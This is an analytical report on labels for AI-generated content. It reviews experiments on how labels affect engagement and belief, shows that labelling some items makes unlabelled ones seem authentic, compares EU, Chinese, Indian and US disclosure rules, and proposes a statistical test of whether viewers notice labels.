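Survey experiments have found mixed effects on engagement. Wittenberg and colleagues' AI banner barely changed what people said they would share, but a team at Copenhagen Business School found a large drop. According to the school's own account (Sørensen, *AI labels reduce social media engagement*), Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer showed almost 700 people identical posts labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. On posts meant to stir feelings, such as a travel influencer's sunset, emotional engagement was about 46 percentage points lower with the AI-generated label and 24 points lower with the AI-enhanced one. On informative posts, the drops were 27 and 13 points.

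These figures probably overstate how much engagement a post in a feed would lose from an AI label. The comparison was with a post labelled as human-made, which may have gained from that label, whereas most posts have no label. Emotional engagement also describes how people feel about a post, and people who feel less may still tap "like".

On TikTok, the measured difference is much smaller. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) analysed posts from before and after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content. In the later journal version, posts with a disclosure received 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one, and about 7% less engagement overall, according to *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, an article by the agency Sherlock Communications.

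TikTok did not assign the disclosures at random, so part of the difference may come from the posts themselves. For instance, creators who disclose may make their videos more hurriedly. The researchers' eight preregistered experiments support the view that disclosure itself lowers engagement. Participants who saw a disclosure assumed the creator had put in less effort, and they felt less connected to the creator. When a disclosure named Photoshop's neural filters, which sound harder to use, people credited the creator with more effort and the loss of connection disappeared.

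Randomised experiments on live platforms would give stronger evidence, but few exist. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* reports one from a car-shopping platform, where researchers varied the labels on AI-written summaries of customer reviews. It covered 152,634 people between November 2024 and August 2025 and recorded whether they asked for a consultation or bought a car. Its title indicates that disclosure backfired, but the result may not apply to people scrolling a feed, who read less carefully and have less at stake than people choosing a car.

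*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports another large field experiment, on computer-generated characters who promote products. Disclosure put people off when the character was very realistic. But among people who had dealt with virtual influencers before, realistic characters with a disclosure drew more engagement than less human-looking ones. The negative reaction may therefore fade as people get used to AI content, though the experiment compared people with different experience and did not follow the same people over time.

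The trial closest to the question has no published results. Deng and Qian (2026), in *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, registered an experiment on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, in January 2026. They planned to divide 1,000 users into five groups, who would see:

- human-written answers without a label
- AI-written answers without a label
- AI-written answers labelled "AI-generated"
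- AI-written answers, revised by a person, with a label saying so
- AI-written answers labelled as AI-generated and accompanied by references or data

Two groups in a registered trial would see AI-written answers that differ only in the label, so the trial could separate readers' reaction to the label from their reaction to the writing. It would use Zhihu's records to count clicks, likes, comments and saved answers, and a questionnaire to measure credibility. Field work was due to end on 30 April, but the registry entry dates from January and still lists the trial as in development.

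The trial may also be too small. With 200 people per group and one credibility score each, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more, but its registration gives a target of 0.2. In earlier experiments, labels often changed belief by less than either amount. Likes and comments are rare, so differences in them would be even harder to detect.

### Who gains from a faint label

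If a label reduces engagement only among people who notice it, the total loss rises with the share who notice. The 7% drop on TikTok is an average over everyone who saw the posts, including those who missed the disclosure. If a third of viewers noticed it, and the whole difference came from the label, those viewers engaged about 21% less. A more conspicuous design that two-thirds noticed would then double the average loss to 14%, if the additional people reacted the same way. A faint one that 5% noticed would reduce it to about 1%. Whoever controls the design can therefore avoid most of the loss while still displaying a label.

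A creator can put the disclosure at the end of a long caption, and a political campaign can choose the smallest legal type. *Drowning in AI Slop* also warns that lower engagement could discourage people from disclosing at all. In the Copenhagen experiments, telling people only after they had seen an AI-enhanced post reduced the loss by about 13 points, which gives creators a reason to disclose late as well as to make the label hard to notice.

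Honest publishers have the same incentive as dishonest ones to make labels easy to miss. Labels lower trust in accurate headlines about as much as in false ones, so a newspaper that uses AI to tidy a correct story loses readers' trust. A scammer may lose less, because many of the people put off by the label would have doubted the offer anyway.

Wessel believes platforms act on this incentive. He told Sørensen that "many AI labels today are easy to overlook" and that this lets platforms comply without making users likely to notice the labels. His evidence includes Meta's count of actions on its AI label, but that count does not show how many people read the label. His experiments tested how people react to labels, not why companies design them as they do. Photographers' complaints gave Meta another motive for moving some labels into a menu. YouTube has made its labels more prominent despite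 the same commercial pressure.

However, disclosing AI use early can protect trust in the institution behind a message. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. When the AI notice came at the start, readers found the message less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but they trusted the institution as much as before. When they learned about the AI only afterwards, their trust in the institution fell substantially.

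For a health agency with a reputation to protect, this is a good argument for a clear label, but its strength depends on how likely discovery is. If exposure damages the agency's reputation five times as much as open disclosure, hiding the AI still does less damage on average when the chance of exposure is below one in five. That chance may often be low, since participants in the experiment did not suspect AI in professional-quality messages unless someone told them. The argument doesn't apply to anonymous accounts that post fakes, because they have no reputation to lose.

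A label can also become faint without anyone intending to hide it. Platforms often show two versions of a design to different users and keep the one that performs better. Suppose a team tests a grey tag that 10% of people notice against a solid box that 50% notice, and people who notice either one like the post 20% less often. Likes fall by 2% with the tag and by 10% with the box. If the team judges designs by engagement, it will keep the tag, and may sincerely believe it is the better design because users seem happier with it. The box would do better in the test only if the team also counted noticing the label as a success.

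## What labelling some content implies about the rest

People who know that a platform labels AI-made pictures may assume that pictures without a label are real. That assumption would be safe if the platform labelled every AI-made picture and people noticed every label. But audits show that platforms miss many AI-made pictures, and people miss many labels, so labelling some fakes can make the others more convincing.

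### The implied truth effect

Psychologists first measured this side effect with fact-checks. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) is named for the rise in belief in unmarked headlines caused by warnings on other headlines. Fact-checkers may have cleared an unmarked headline, or they may never have looked at it. Anyone who thinks they might have cleared it has a reason to believe it slightly more than if there were no warnings at all.

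In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited online in 2017 rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false, laid out as Facebook posts. Some participants saw no warnings. For the others, six of the 12 false headlines had the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook used at the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 among people who saw no warnings. Among people who saw warnings, tagged false headlines averaged 0.187 and untagged false headlines averaged 0.229. True headlines, which were all untagged, averaged 0.530 in the group without warnings and 0.542 in the group with them.

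The gain for untagged headlines was about a third as large as the drop for tagged ones. Both effects were small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the tag or did not understand it. Some of those who had seen warnings were asked about the untagged headlines, and 21.5% of them said that these had passed a check.

In the second experiment, in 2019, 1,568 people said which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Another group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true ones.

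| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | None shown | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines with a stamp | None shown | None shown | 46.0% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When the only stamps were "FALSE", participants' willingness to share the four unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this increase. The share of participants who thought unstamped headlines had passed a check also fell, from 38.3% to 16.0%.

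Participants who saw only "FALSE" stamps had good reason to trust the unstamped headlines more, because 16 of those 20 were true (80%), compared with 50% of the whole set. That extra trust also helped the four unstamped headlines that were false. When both stamps were used, half of the eight unstamped headlines were true, so a missing stamp gave no information about whether a headline was true. Participants were still less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps at all, by nearly six points for true headlines.

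### Experiments with AI labels

Putting a label such as "AI-generated" on some items can make people more likely to believe that unlabelled items are real. Researchers now call this the implied authenticity effect. *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, a guide from First Draft, an organisation that worked on misinformation, asked early on whether labels would create an "implied un-manipulated effect". *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a policy paper published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also urged policy designers to consider what viewers would infer about unlabelled content.

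Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it in April 2025 on 877 German Instagram users with an average age of 31. Each participant saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly on politics. Six had real news photographs, and six had pictures generated or altered with AI, such as one of Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the boxing ring. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, were labelled. One group saw a process label ("AI-generated") and the other a harm label ("Misleading"). Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

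Without a label, the AI pictures scored about 0.27 on average and the real photographs about 0.63. Both labels lowered the scores of the pictures that carried them by about 0.09, and the harm label had no larger effect than the process label. The scores of unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth as much.

That rise combines two changes with opposite effects on accuracy. Belief in the real photographs rose by 0.024, which was statistically significant and made participants more accurate. Belief in the unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, which was not significant. The experiment was too small to show whether the two figures differ, so it does not settle whether labels make unlabelled fakes more convincing.

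Increasing belief in real photographs is useful because people often doubt them. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, participants correctly identified about 82% of AI-generated political images but only 64% of authentic ones.

Results from other experiments conflict on whether the effect exists. The largest study, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, reports two survey experiments on political news posts with 11,044 people in total. Labelling only some of the AI-generated media made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels on some headlines did not significantly change ratings of the others, whether people or AI had written them. "False" labels had no significant effect on ratings of unlabelled true headlines either. However, they divided their participants among several conditions, and could easily have missed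 an effect as small as the one in Pennycook's first experiment.

*It Works When It Works* offers another explanation for the weak results. Its second experiment found almost no overall change in how people judged unlabelled AI images after seeing labelled ones. The paper attributes this to two opposing reactions, with labels implying that later unlabelled images were authentic but also making people more suspicious of images in general. This account is plausible but not established, because splitting a near-zero total effect into two opposing effects takes stronger assumptions than comparing two groups.

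Labels can also affect belief in false claims that have nothing to do with AI. In the survey for *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged 24 news posts, each pairing a true or false claim with a real or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels. A second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image and no real ones. For a third group, the label was missing from one in three AI images and wrongly placed on one in three real photographs.

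Compared with the group that saw no labels, the two groups that saw them were better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but they believed true claims with AI images less often and false claims with real photographs more often. Their belief in true claims with real photographs did not differ. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

Participants apparently treated the label as a judgment of the claim, although it described only the image. Even if every AI image were labelled, an old flood photograph captioned with the wrong country would correctly have no label, and this result suggests that some people would take the missing label as support for the caption.

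### How likely an unlabelled image is to be AI-made

A short calculation shows how much people can learn from not seeing a label. Let p be the share of images that are AI-made, c the share of those that carry a label, and n the noticing rate. If no real photograph carries a label, the chance that an image is AI-made when the viewer has seen no label on it is:

p(1 − cn) / [p(1 − cn) + 1 − p]

Suppose a person scrolls past 1,000 images, 300 of them AI-made, on a platform that labels 30% of the AI images. If the person notices every label, they see 90. They see no label on the other 910 images, but 210 of those (23%) are AI-made. The table shows how this percentage changes with label coverage and the share of labels people notice. All the numbers are illustrative.

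| AI images with a label (c) | Labels that the person notices (n) | Chance that an image is AI-made if the person saw no label |
|---|---|---|
| None | None to notice | 30% |
| 30% | 100% | 23% |
| 45% | 100% | 19% |
| 90% | 100% | 4% |
| 90% | 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 10% | 28% |

If a platform labels 90% of AI images (c = 0.9), the chance that an apparently unlabelled image is AI falls to 4% for someone who notices every label (n = 1). For someone who notices half of them, the chance is 19%, the same as if the platform labelled 45% and they noticed every label. Only the product of c and n matters, so overlooking a label misleads people as much as the platform never applying it.

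People rarely know which labels they have missed. If a platform labels 90% of AI images and a person notices half the labels, they see no label on 165 of the 300 AI images, although 135 of those, about four in five, had one on the screen. If they know the coverage is 90% and believe they notice every label, they will estimate a 4% chance that an image is AI-generated when they see no label on it. The actual chance is 19%. With the 61% coverage in the September 2026 upload test, and half the labels noticed, it is 23%, not much below the 30% for a platform with no labels.

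The formula also treats all AI images alike, although people who want to deceive others are less likely to label their work. Suppose that 280 of the 300 AI images are harmless and 20 are deceptive fakes, that 90% of the harmless ones have a label, and that only 10% of the fakes do. Even if the person notices every label, 746 images remain without one, and 18 of these are deceptive:

18 / 746 ≈ 2.4%

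Without labels, 20 images in 1,000, or 2%, would have been deceptive. The labels make an unlabelled image much less likely to be AI-made (6% instead of 30%) but slightly more likely to be a deceptive fake. People who become less wary of deception when they see no label are therefore mistaken.

### When labels lower belief in fakes overall

A platform that labels some fakes lowers belief in those and may raise belief in the rest. If d is the drop for labelled fakes and r is the rise for unlabelled ones, labelling lowers average belief in fakes only if the labelled share is larger than:

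r / (d + r)

This threshold is about 26% with the estimates from the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, and about 32% with the sharing figures from their second. The threshold is lower for AI labels because they appear to have a weaker side effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a drop of about 0.09 and a rise of 0.019, which gives a threshold of about 17%, or about 11% with their smaller estimate for unlabelled AI pictures.

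The audit of public posts found platform labels on 33% of deepfakes about sensitive topics, which is above all these thresholds, though only just above the one for fact-checks. But survey participants probably notice most labels. If people scrolling a feed notice only half, a platform that labels 33% of fakes in effect labels 16.5%, close to the 17% threshold, and labelling would have almost no effect on average belief in fakes. This calculation assumes that people notice enough labels to know that the platform uses them, because someone who has never seen a label has no reason to draw conclusions from its absence.

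The thresholds are rough, since the rise in the German experiment could plausibly be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.031. They also leave out the benefit of restoring some trust in real photographs. Even so, they give platforms a reason to label more AI content and get more people to notice the labels before relying on them to protect anyone.

Better labelling makes each fake that escapes it more convincing. When 30% of AI images are labelled, a sensible person remains wary of unlabelled ones, but at 90% they have much less reason to be. Although fewer fakes get through, each is more useful to its maker, so deceivers have a growing incentive to strip the marks from their files as labelling improves.

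### Labels for human-made content

One remedy is to label real photographs as well, so that a missing label no longer suggests that an image is real. If the platform puts a "human-made" label on a share h of real photographs, and people notice both labels equally often, the formula becomes:

p(1 − cn) / [p(1 − cn) + (1 − p)(1 − hn)]

If c and h are equal, the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made is p, the same as with no labels. The "TRUE" stamps are an example of this, because the researchers put them on the same share of headlines as the "FALSE" ones. Labelling only a few human-made images has little effect. With 30% of AI images labelled and every label noticed, labelling 5% of real photographs raises the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made only from 23% to 24%.

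Labelling nearly all real photographs would cause a different problem. With 90% of real photographs and 30% of AI images labelled, 75% of unlabelled images would be AI-made. People would be right to distrust most of them, but they would also distrust the 70 genuine photographs among the 280 unlabelled images. These would tend to come from people with older phones or from apps that remove metadata. Participants became less willing to share unstamped true headlines, which is an early sign of this problem.

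The platform also needs evidence that a photograph is real. It can use Content Credentials from a camera that supports them, if the credentials survive editing and uploading. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* cites YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice, which relies on such credentials, as a good example. However, YouTube put the notice in the video description, where few people look. The credentials can also mislead, since someone can point a certified camera at a screen showing a fake. A creator's own declaration would be easier to collect, but people who want to deceive others would also declare their photographs real.

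Research on AI labels has not yet shown that labelling human-made content works as a remedy. Pawelczyk and colleagues proposed a "Human-made" label but did not test it. Mitrevska and colleagues labelled pictures of faces "Made by a human", but mainly to study how people examine a labelled picture. Gallegos and colleagues tested a human-expert label and found that it made no significant difference, but each reader saw only one message, so the experiment could not show how such a label affects readers' responses to other messages.

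The "TRUE" stamp is still the closest test of a "human-made" label, but the stamp was about whether a headline's claim was true, and the label is only about how someone made a picture. On a real photograph with a false caption, the label might make the caption more believable, especially since people already treat AI labels as judgments of whether a claim is true.

Labelling both kinds of content could also make people judge disclosed AI work more harshly. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people read human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when people believed the set contained both human and AI-written profiles. Labelling both kinds side by side would make that mixture obvious.

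### Marking unchecked items and stating coverage

A platform could put a mark such as "Origin not checked" on everything it cannot classify, instead of vouching for real photographs. This would remove the ambiguity behind the implied truth effect without requiring proof that a picture is real. It would also help when labels are delayed. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked email showing that in 2017 Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. Until the tag appeared, the story looked the same as one that had passed a check.

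The main drawback is the number of marks. On a platform that labels 30% of AI images and no real ones, 910 of the 1,000 images in the example would need the mark. People quickly get used to notices that frequent, and the mark would compete for attention with the few AI labels. The mark might also harm genuine creators, because "Suspected AI" put people off videos more than a firm AI label did in experiments by Gong and colleagues. "Not checked" is less accusing, but it leaves people in doubt. Neither of Pennycook's experiments tested such a mark, since unchecked headlines had no stamp.

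Stating coverage, for example that a platform labels about 60% of AI images, would take up the least space. In Pennycook's second experiment, everyone read beforehand that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines, and people who saw only "FALSE" stamps were also told that unstamped headlines were either true or unchecked. The implied truth effect still appeared. This does not show that stating coverage fails, because all groups read the same figure, and a figure as high as 75% gives people good reason to trust unstamped headlines. A fair test would give different groups different figures, or none. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* calls for similar experiments that tell people how often the labelling system makes mistakes.

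An accurate coverage figure is also hard to produce. The platform would have to estimate how many AI images it missed, which requires regular audits with files of known origin and checks on what people post. A single average would hide the lower coverage of deepfakes on sensitive topics. The figure would also include labels that people didn't notice. If a platform labelled 90% of AI images and people noticed half of the labels, it could truthfully advertise 90% coverage, but anyone who relied on that figure would underestimate the chance that an apparently unlabelled image is AI-made by a factor of almost five.

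## Writing a disclosure rule and testing designs against it

A platform that labels 90% of its AI images can satisfy a rule that only counts labels, even if people overlook half of the labels. Lawmakers can write a disclosure rule in three basic ways. An existence rule requires a label and leaves its design to whoever publishes the content. A form rule fixes features of the label, such as its wording, letter height or time on screen. A performance standard requires a result, such as a minimum share of people who notice the label, and leaves the design open.

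An inspector can enforce an existence rule by looking for the label, and a form rule by measuring the label's size and how long it appears. Neither check shows whether ordinary viewers noticed the label. A performance standard addresses that directly, but enforcing it requires an experiment.

None of the main rules in force in December 2026 specifies what share of people must notice a label. Most require labels to meet a standard such as "clear" or "conspicuous", without a way to measure whether they do.

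| Rule | Form it fixes | Result it describes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(5) | None | Clear and distinguishable by first exposure |
| China's standard GB 45438-2025 | Words, position, letter height, seconds on screen | Clear and distinguishable lettering |
| India's rules of February 2026 | None | Clear and prominent |
| New York's law on synthetic performers in advertisements | None | Conspicuous |
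| California's AI Transparency Act | None | Clear, conspicuous and understandable to a reasonable person |
| Florida's law on political advertisements | Exact words, height, length of spoken notice | Clearly readable |
| US Federal Trade Commission's test for advertising disclosures | None | Difficult to miss |

### The European Union's unmeasured result

Article 50 of the AI Act requires "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts. People acting in a purely private capacity are exempt. Under paragraph 5, the disclosure must be clear and distinguishable, and people must receive it by the time they first see or hear the content.

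The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 interpret these words. A disclosure is clear if the people concerned can notice, access and easily understand it. It is distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from its surroundings. Text under layers of menus or in terms of use does not comply. First exposure applies to each viewer separately, so a publisher who expects people to join a video late should repeat the notice where possible. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

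This comes close to a performance standard, because a label that people can easily miss does not comply. But the Commission gives no figure for how many people may miss it. In Wojdynski and Evans's experiment, 40% of readers looked at a disclosure at the top of a page. A publisher with that result could argue that many readers noticed the label, and a regulator could reply that most did not. A publisher who loses the argument faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

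The voluntary Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 gives more detail. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. Publishers who do not sign must show that their own measures are adequate.

Under the Code of Practice, the main element of the label must be the letters "AI" in English, unless national language law rules that out. A German publisher would therefore normally use "AI", even for readers more used to "KI". Signatories can choose the label's size, colour and style as long as people can read and recognise it, and the EU icon is optional. The label must be on the content, or appear to be, in a place where people recognise it at once without tapping anything, such as the top right corner.

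The Code requires a label to stay visible for a "sufficient duration to be noticed under normal exposure conditions", but gives no number of seconds. A video needs a label at the start, after interruptions such as advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals. The Code recommends continuous display but does not require it. Sound recordings need a short spoken notice at the start. For plainly artistic or satirical works, the notice can appear in the description, in the credits or on an entrance ticket.

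The first draft of the Code, published by the European Commission (2025) in December, invited academic studies of how well citizens recognise AI content. AlgoSoc called user testing before deployment "essential" in its written contribution. The final Code's testing requirements mainly cover machine-readable marks, which people cannot see. Companies that make AI generators must test these marks before launch and regularly afterwards, under realistic conditions. Publishers must check, where appropriate, that their visible labels follow the design and placement instructions, but they do not have to test whether people notice the labels.

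European law also assigns the labeling duty to someone who may not control the screen where the label appears. A platform that only hosts a deepfake is not its deployer, so the person who made it is responsible for the label. The Commission expects deployers to use contracts and interface settings to keep their labels visible. A broadcaster can negotiate this with a distributor, but a small company cannot tell Instagram where to put "AI info". It can still put its own label in the picture, which is the Code's preferred placement.

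### China's measurements

China regulates both the label and the platform. Under the central government's Measures, in force since September 2025, a platform must check each file for a mark. If it finds one, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the user declares AI use, it says that the content may be AI-generated. If only its own detection points to AI, it says that it suspects AI. This last rule requires the kind of doubtful wording that made viewers avoid videos in Gong and colleagues' experiments.

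The Measures also allow AI services to give users a copy without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep a record for at least six months. This helps a film studio that wants a clean image, but it makes the first visible label depend on the user's honesty.

The exact dimensions come from GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard with almost the force of law. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) is the original, and Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* contains an English translation.

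| Content | Position | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Edge or corner | Letters 5% as high as the shortest side |
| Video | Edge or corner, from the opening frame | The same height, for two seconds at normal speed |
| Sound | Beginning, middle or end | A spoken notice, or a short-long-short-short rhythm |
| Text | Beginning, middle or end | "AI" and a word such as "generated", or a raised "AI" |

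The 5% rule produces readable text on a phone. An upright video that fills a screen 7 cm wide needs letters 3.5 mm high, which span about 0.67 degrees when viewed from 30 cm. A widescreen video on the same upright phone is just under 4 cm tall, so it needs letters only 2 mm high, which span 0.38 degrees. People with normal sight can read either size if they look straight at it. But the standard sets no minimum contrast, so a label can have the right height and still be almost invisible against a pale sky.

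The rules on position and time have less support. In a full-screen video, corners are far from where most people look. A viewer who takes one second to find a two-second label has one second left to read it, which is enough for the shortest wording. But two seconds is less than the minimum that Boerman and van Reijmersdal recommended for sponsorship notices. People who join later also miss a label on the opening frame, and the standard makes later labels optional.

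The sound rhythm is Morse code for "AI". It is shorter than a sentence, but a listener who doesn't know the convention learns nothing from it. The EU Code allows similar sound signals only if the publisher also explains them to the public.

### India's 10% rule

India proposed a much larger number. According to Freshfields, its draft rules of October 2025 would have required a label over at least 10% of the surface of visual content and a disclaimer during the first 10% of a sound recording. The final rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026, dropped both figures and require content to be "clearly and prominently labelled". Platforms had ten days to comply (Hogan Lovells, 2026). The rules cover synthetic sound and pictures that appear real.

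On a square picture 7 cm wide, a label covering 10% of the area, as the Indian proposal required, would fill a strip 7 mm high across the full width. The shortest Chinese label would cover about 1%. The proposal required the larger label without evidence that people would notice it more often, and in Benway's tests, colour attracted more attention than size. Under the proposal's audio rule, an hour-long podcast would begin with a six-minute disclaimer if the disclaimer had to fill the whole first 10%.

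Companies objected to the loss of space. MyInd's *Prominent AI labels, faster takedowns* quotes a senior official saying firms thought a label of that size would make content less appealing. The objection is reasonable for a cartoon but weaker for a convincing fake of a real event.

In April 2026, India's IT ministry again moved to prescribe the label's form, proposing to replace "prominent visibility" with "continuous and clearly visible display" for the whole duration of the content. ThePrint explains that a label in the opening seconds would no longer be enough. The ministry took comments until 7 May, according to Outlook Money (2026). It is unclear whether the ministry has adopted the wording. On 22 August, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) described another part of the same package as still a proposal, which the ministry might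 issue separately.

### American words and adjectives

New York's law on synthetic performers has applied since June 2026. Advertisers must "conspicuously" disclose when they knowingly produce an advertisement containing a computer-generated person who looks like a human performer but is not recognisable as a real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law exempts audio advertisements. It requires a disclosure to exist, but "conspicuously" is its only description of how noticeable the disclosure must be, and it does not define the word.

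California's AI Transparency Act applies to AI generators with more than a million monthly users, and a 2025 amendment moved its starting date to 2 August 2026. The generator must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and sound, and must offer users the option of a visible one, which a user who wants to deceive people can decline. From January 2027, large platforms will have to read the hidden disclosures and let users inspect them, so a Californian viewer may still have to open something to learn that AI made a picture.

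Some state election laws go further and specify the exact wording. If viewers misunderstand the required words, as they did with Michigan's notice, the legislature has to amend the law, whereas a company can correct its own label in an afternoon.

On television and video, Florida's notice must be readable throughout and occupy at least 4% of the picture's height. On the phone in the earlier example, that is about 5 mm for an upright video but 1.6 mm for a widescreen one. In audio, the notice must last at least three seconds. Its 14 words take more than five seconds at a normal speaking speed, so the minimum affects only very rushed readings.

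The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has long used an approach closer to a performance standard. Its endorsement guides, revised in 2023, define "clear and conspicuous" as difficult to miss and easily understandable by ordinary consumers. FTC staff wrote in 2013 guidance on online advertising that the final test is whether consumers actually receive the information, whatever the type size or position.

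An advertiser can therefore follow all the design advice and still break the law, or use an unusual design and comply. The drawback is that the FTC usually judges a disclosure only after consumers have seen it. Its design advice has also sometimes been wrong, as with the top-of-page position it recommended for disclosures on sponsored articles.

### How much evidence each requirement has

Some requirements rest on direct evidence about AI labels, some on research into other notices, and some on nothing that measures attention.

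| Requirement | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Visible without a tap (EU) | Strong | Users act on Meta's label about 6 times per 100,000 displays |
| The letters "AI" in the label (EU Code, China) | Strong | Participants rated AI wording best at explaining how an image was made |
| Words beside an icon (EU icon) | Strong | The EU's user tests, MediaScience and an older television study agree |
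| Minimum time on screen (EU without a figure, China two seconds) | Borrowed | Television sponsorship notices did better at six seconds than at three |
| Notice at the start (EU, China) | Borrowed | Sponsorship notices before or during a programme did better than notices at the end |
| Spoken notice for sound (EU, China, Florida) | Borrowed | Sponsorship notices on radio and in an online game |
| One common icon (EU, optional) | Borrowed | Security warnings lose attention as they become familiar |
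| Continuous display (Florida, India's proposal) | Absent | MediaScience found no reliable difference between continuous and early text |
| Edge or corner (China, EU example) | Absent | Studies of web pages suggest that people often skip the edges |
| Letter height or area (China, Florida, India's draft) | Absent | No experiment has compared noticing rates at these sizes |

The evidence described as "strong" is only relatively strong. The evidence for using the word "AI" in a label concerns whether people understand it, and the evidence against hiding labels comes from counting taps. We don't need an experiment to justify showing a label continuously for people who join a video late, because they would miss one shown only at the start.

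The exact figures in the laws have the least support. Nobody has shown that 5% of the shortest side is better than 3%, or that two seconds are enough. Lawmakers who fix such figures are guessing, and every company then has to comply, even one with a better design. A sensible form rule would require what the strong evidence supports (plain words, the letters "AI", a label visible without tapping) and leave size, position and timing to testing.

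### A test for noticing

European medicines law already uses a performance standard for printed information. Drug companies must test package leaflets on members of the public, and the European Commission's 2009 guideline accepts a leaflet if 90% of people can find a given piece of information and 90% of those understand it. The product is 81%. Testers usually question 20 people and need 16 of them to succeed. But they ask people to search for the information, and nobody asks a person scrolling a feed to search for an AI label. A label test has to measure what people notice when they are not looking for it:

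1. The tester builds a feed of about 30 recent posts, chosen at random, and a similar series of full-screen videos. Some of the posts have AI labels, at about the rate users normally see them. One post, between the fifth and the fifteenth, has the design under test.
2. The tester recruits people who own both a phone and a computer, describes the study as research on browsing, and assigns each person at random to one device and one format. A randomly chosen half see the same material without the label under test.
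3. Participants scroll at their own speed and can skip anything. Software records whether the tested post appeared on their screen.
4. Straight afterwards, participants describe what they remember about the post. They then see it again with the label area covered, and answer whether it had a notice, what the notice said and what it meant.
5. The tester counts everyone who reached the post, including those who noticed nothing, and calculates the noticing rate with the correction for guessing described earlier.

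The tester can leave out people who stopped scrolling before they reached the post, because a label they never reached cannot have influenced them. People who reached the post but missed the label have to stay in the analysis.

The tester should report each combination of device and format separately. A design that 95% of people notice on a computer and 70% on a phone averages 82.5%, which would hide its failure on the device many people use most.

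A smaller eye-tracking study with the same feed could show why people miss a label. A label they never looked at needs a better position or colour, while one they looked at but could not identify needs better wording.

### The pass mark and the number of participants

Suppose the law requires 80% of people to notice the label, and 85% of the participants in a test do. The true rate among all users could be lower than 85% because the participants are only a sample. A regulator can allow for this by requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 80%:

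lower bound = p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share who noticed and n is the number of participants. With 400 participants, the lower bound is 0.85 − 0.035, or about 81.5%, and the design passes. With 100 participants, it is 0.85 − 0.07, or about 78%, and the design fails.

Under this rule, a company with a good design is more likely to pass if it pays for a larger sample. With 100 participants, 87 have to notice the label, and a design that 85% of all users would notice passes only about a third of the time. With 400 participants, 335 have to notice it, and the same design passes about four times in five, while one that exactly 80% would notice passes only about 3% of the time. To be nearly certain of passing with 400 participants, a company needs a design that about 88% of users would notice.

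A rule that required only 80% of the sample to notice would have the opposite effect. A design with a true rate of 75% would pass a 20-person test about 41% of the time, and a company that ran three such tests would have an 80% chance of passing at least once. Companies should therefore register each test in advance and report every result.

These figures assume that the tester can directly observe whether people notice the label. Answers to a recognition question are less certain, because some people claim to have seen a label that was not there. If 20% of the unlabelled group do so, a corrected rate of 85% from 400 labelled and 400 unlabelled participants has a lower bound of about 81%, which still narrowly passes. Testing two devices and two formats with groups of this size takes 3,200 people.

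The 80% figure is only an example, and it may be too high to start with. Nobody has published a noticing rate for AI labels in a realistic feed. In the findings on sponsored articles, only the boxed notice in the middle of the story would have met that minimum, and people have less time to notice a label in a feed. A legislator who began at 80% could make most current labels illegal without knowing whether any design can do better. It would be wiser to require large platforms to publish their noticing rates for a year, set the minimum near what the best designs achieve, and then raise it.

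A pass shows only that people notice the label when it appears, so a regulator also needs upload audits.

### Who should run the test, and how often

A company that designs, runs and grades its own test has an incentive to make it easy to pass. The regulator should choose the posts, the questions and the laboratory, and the company should pay. In the EU, the national authorities that enforce the AI Act could do this together, or the signatories' task force could maintain a common feed and questionnaire under the authorities' supervision. Researchers should be able to see the results and repeat the test.
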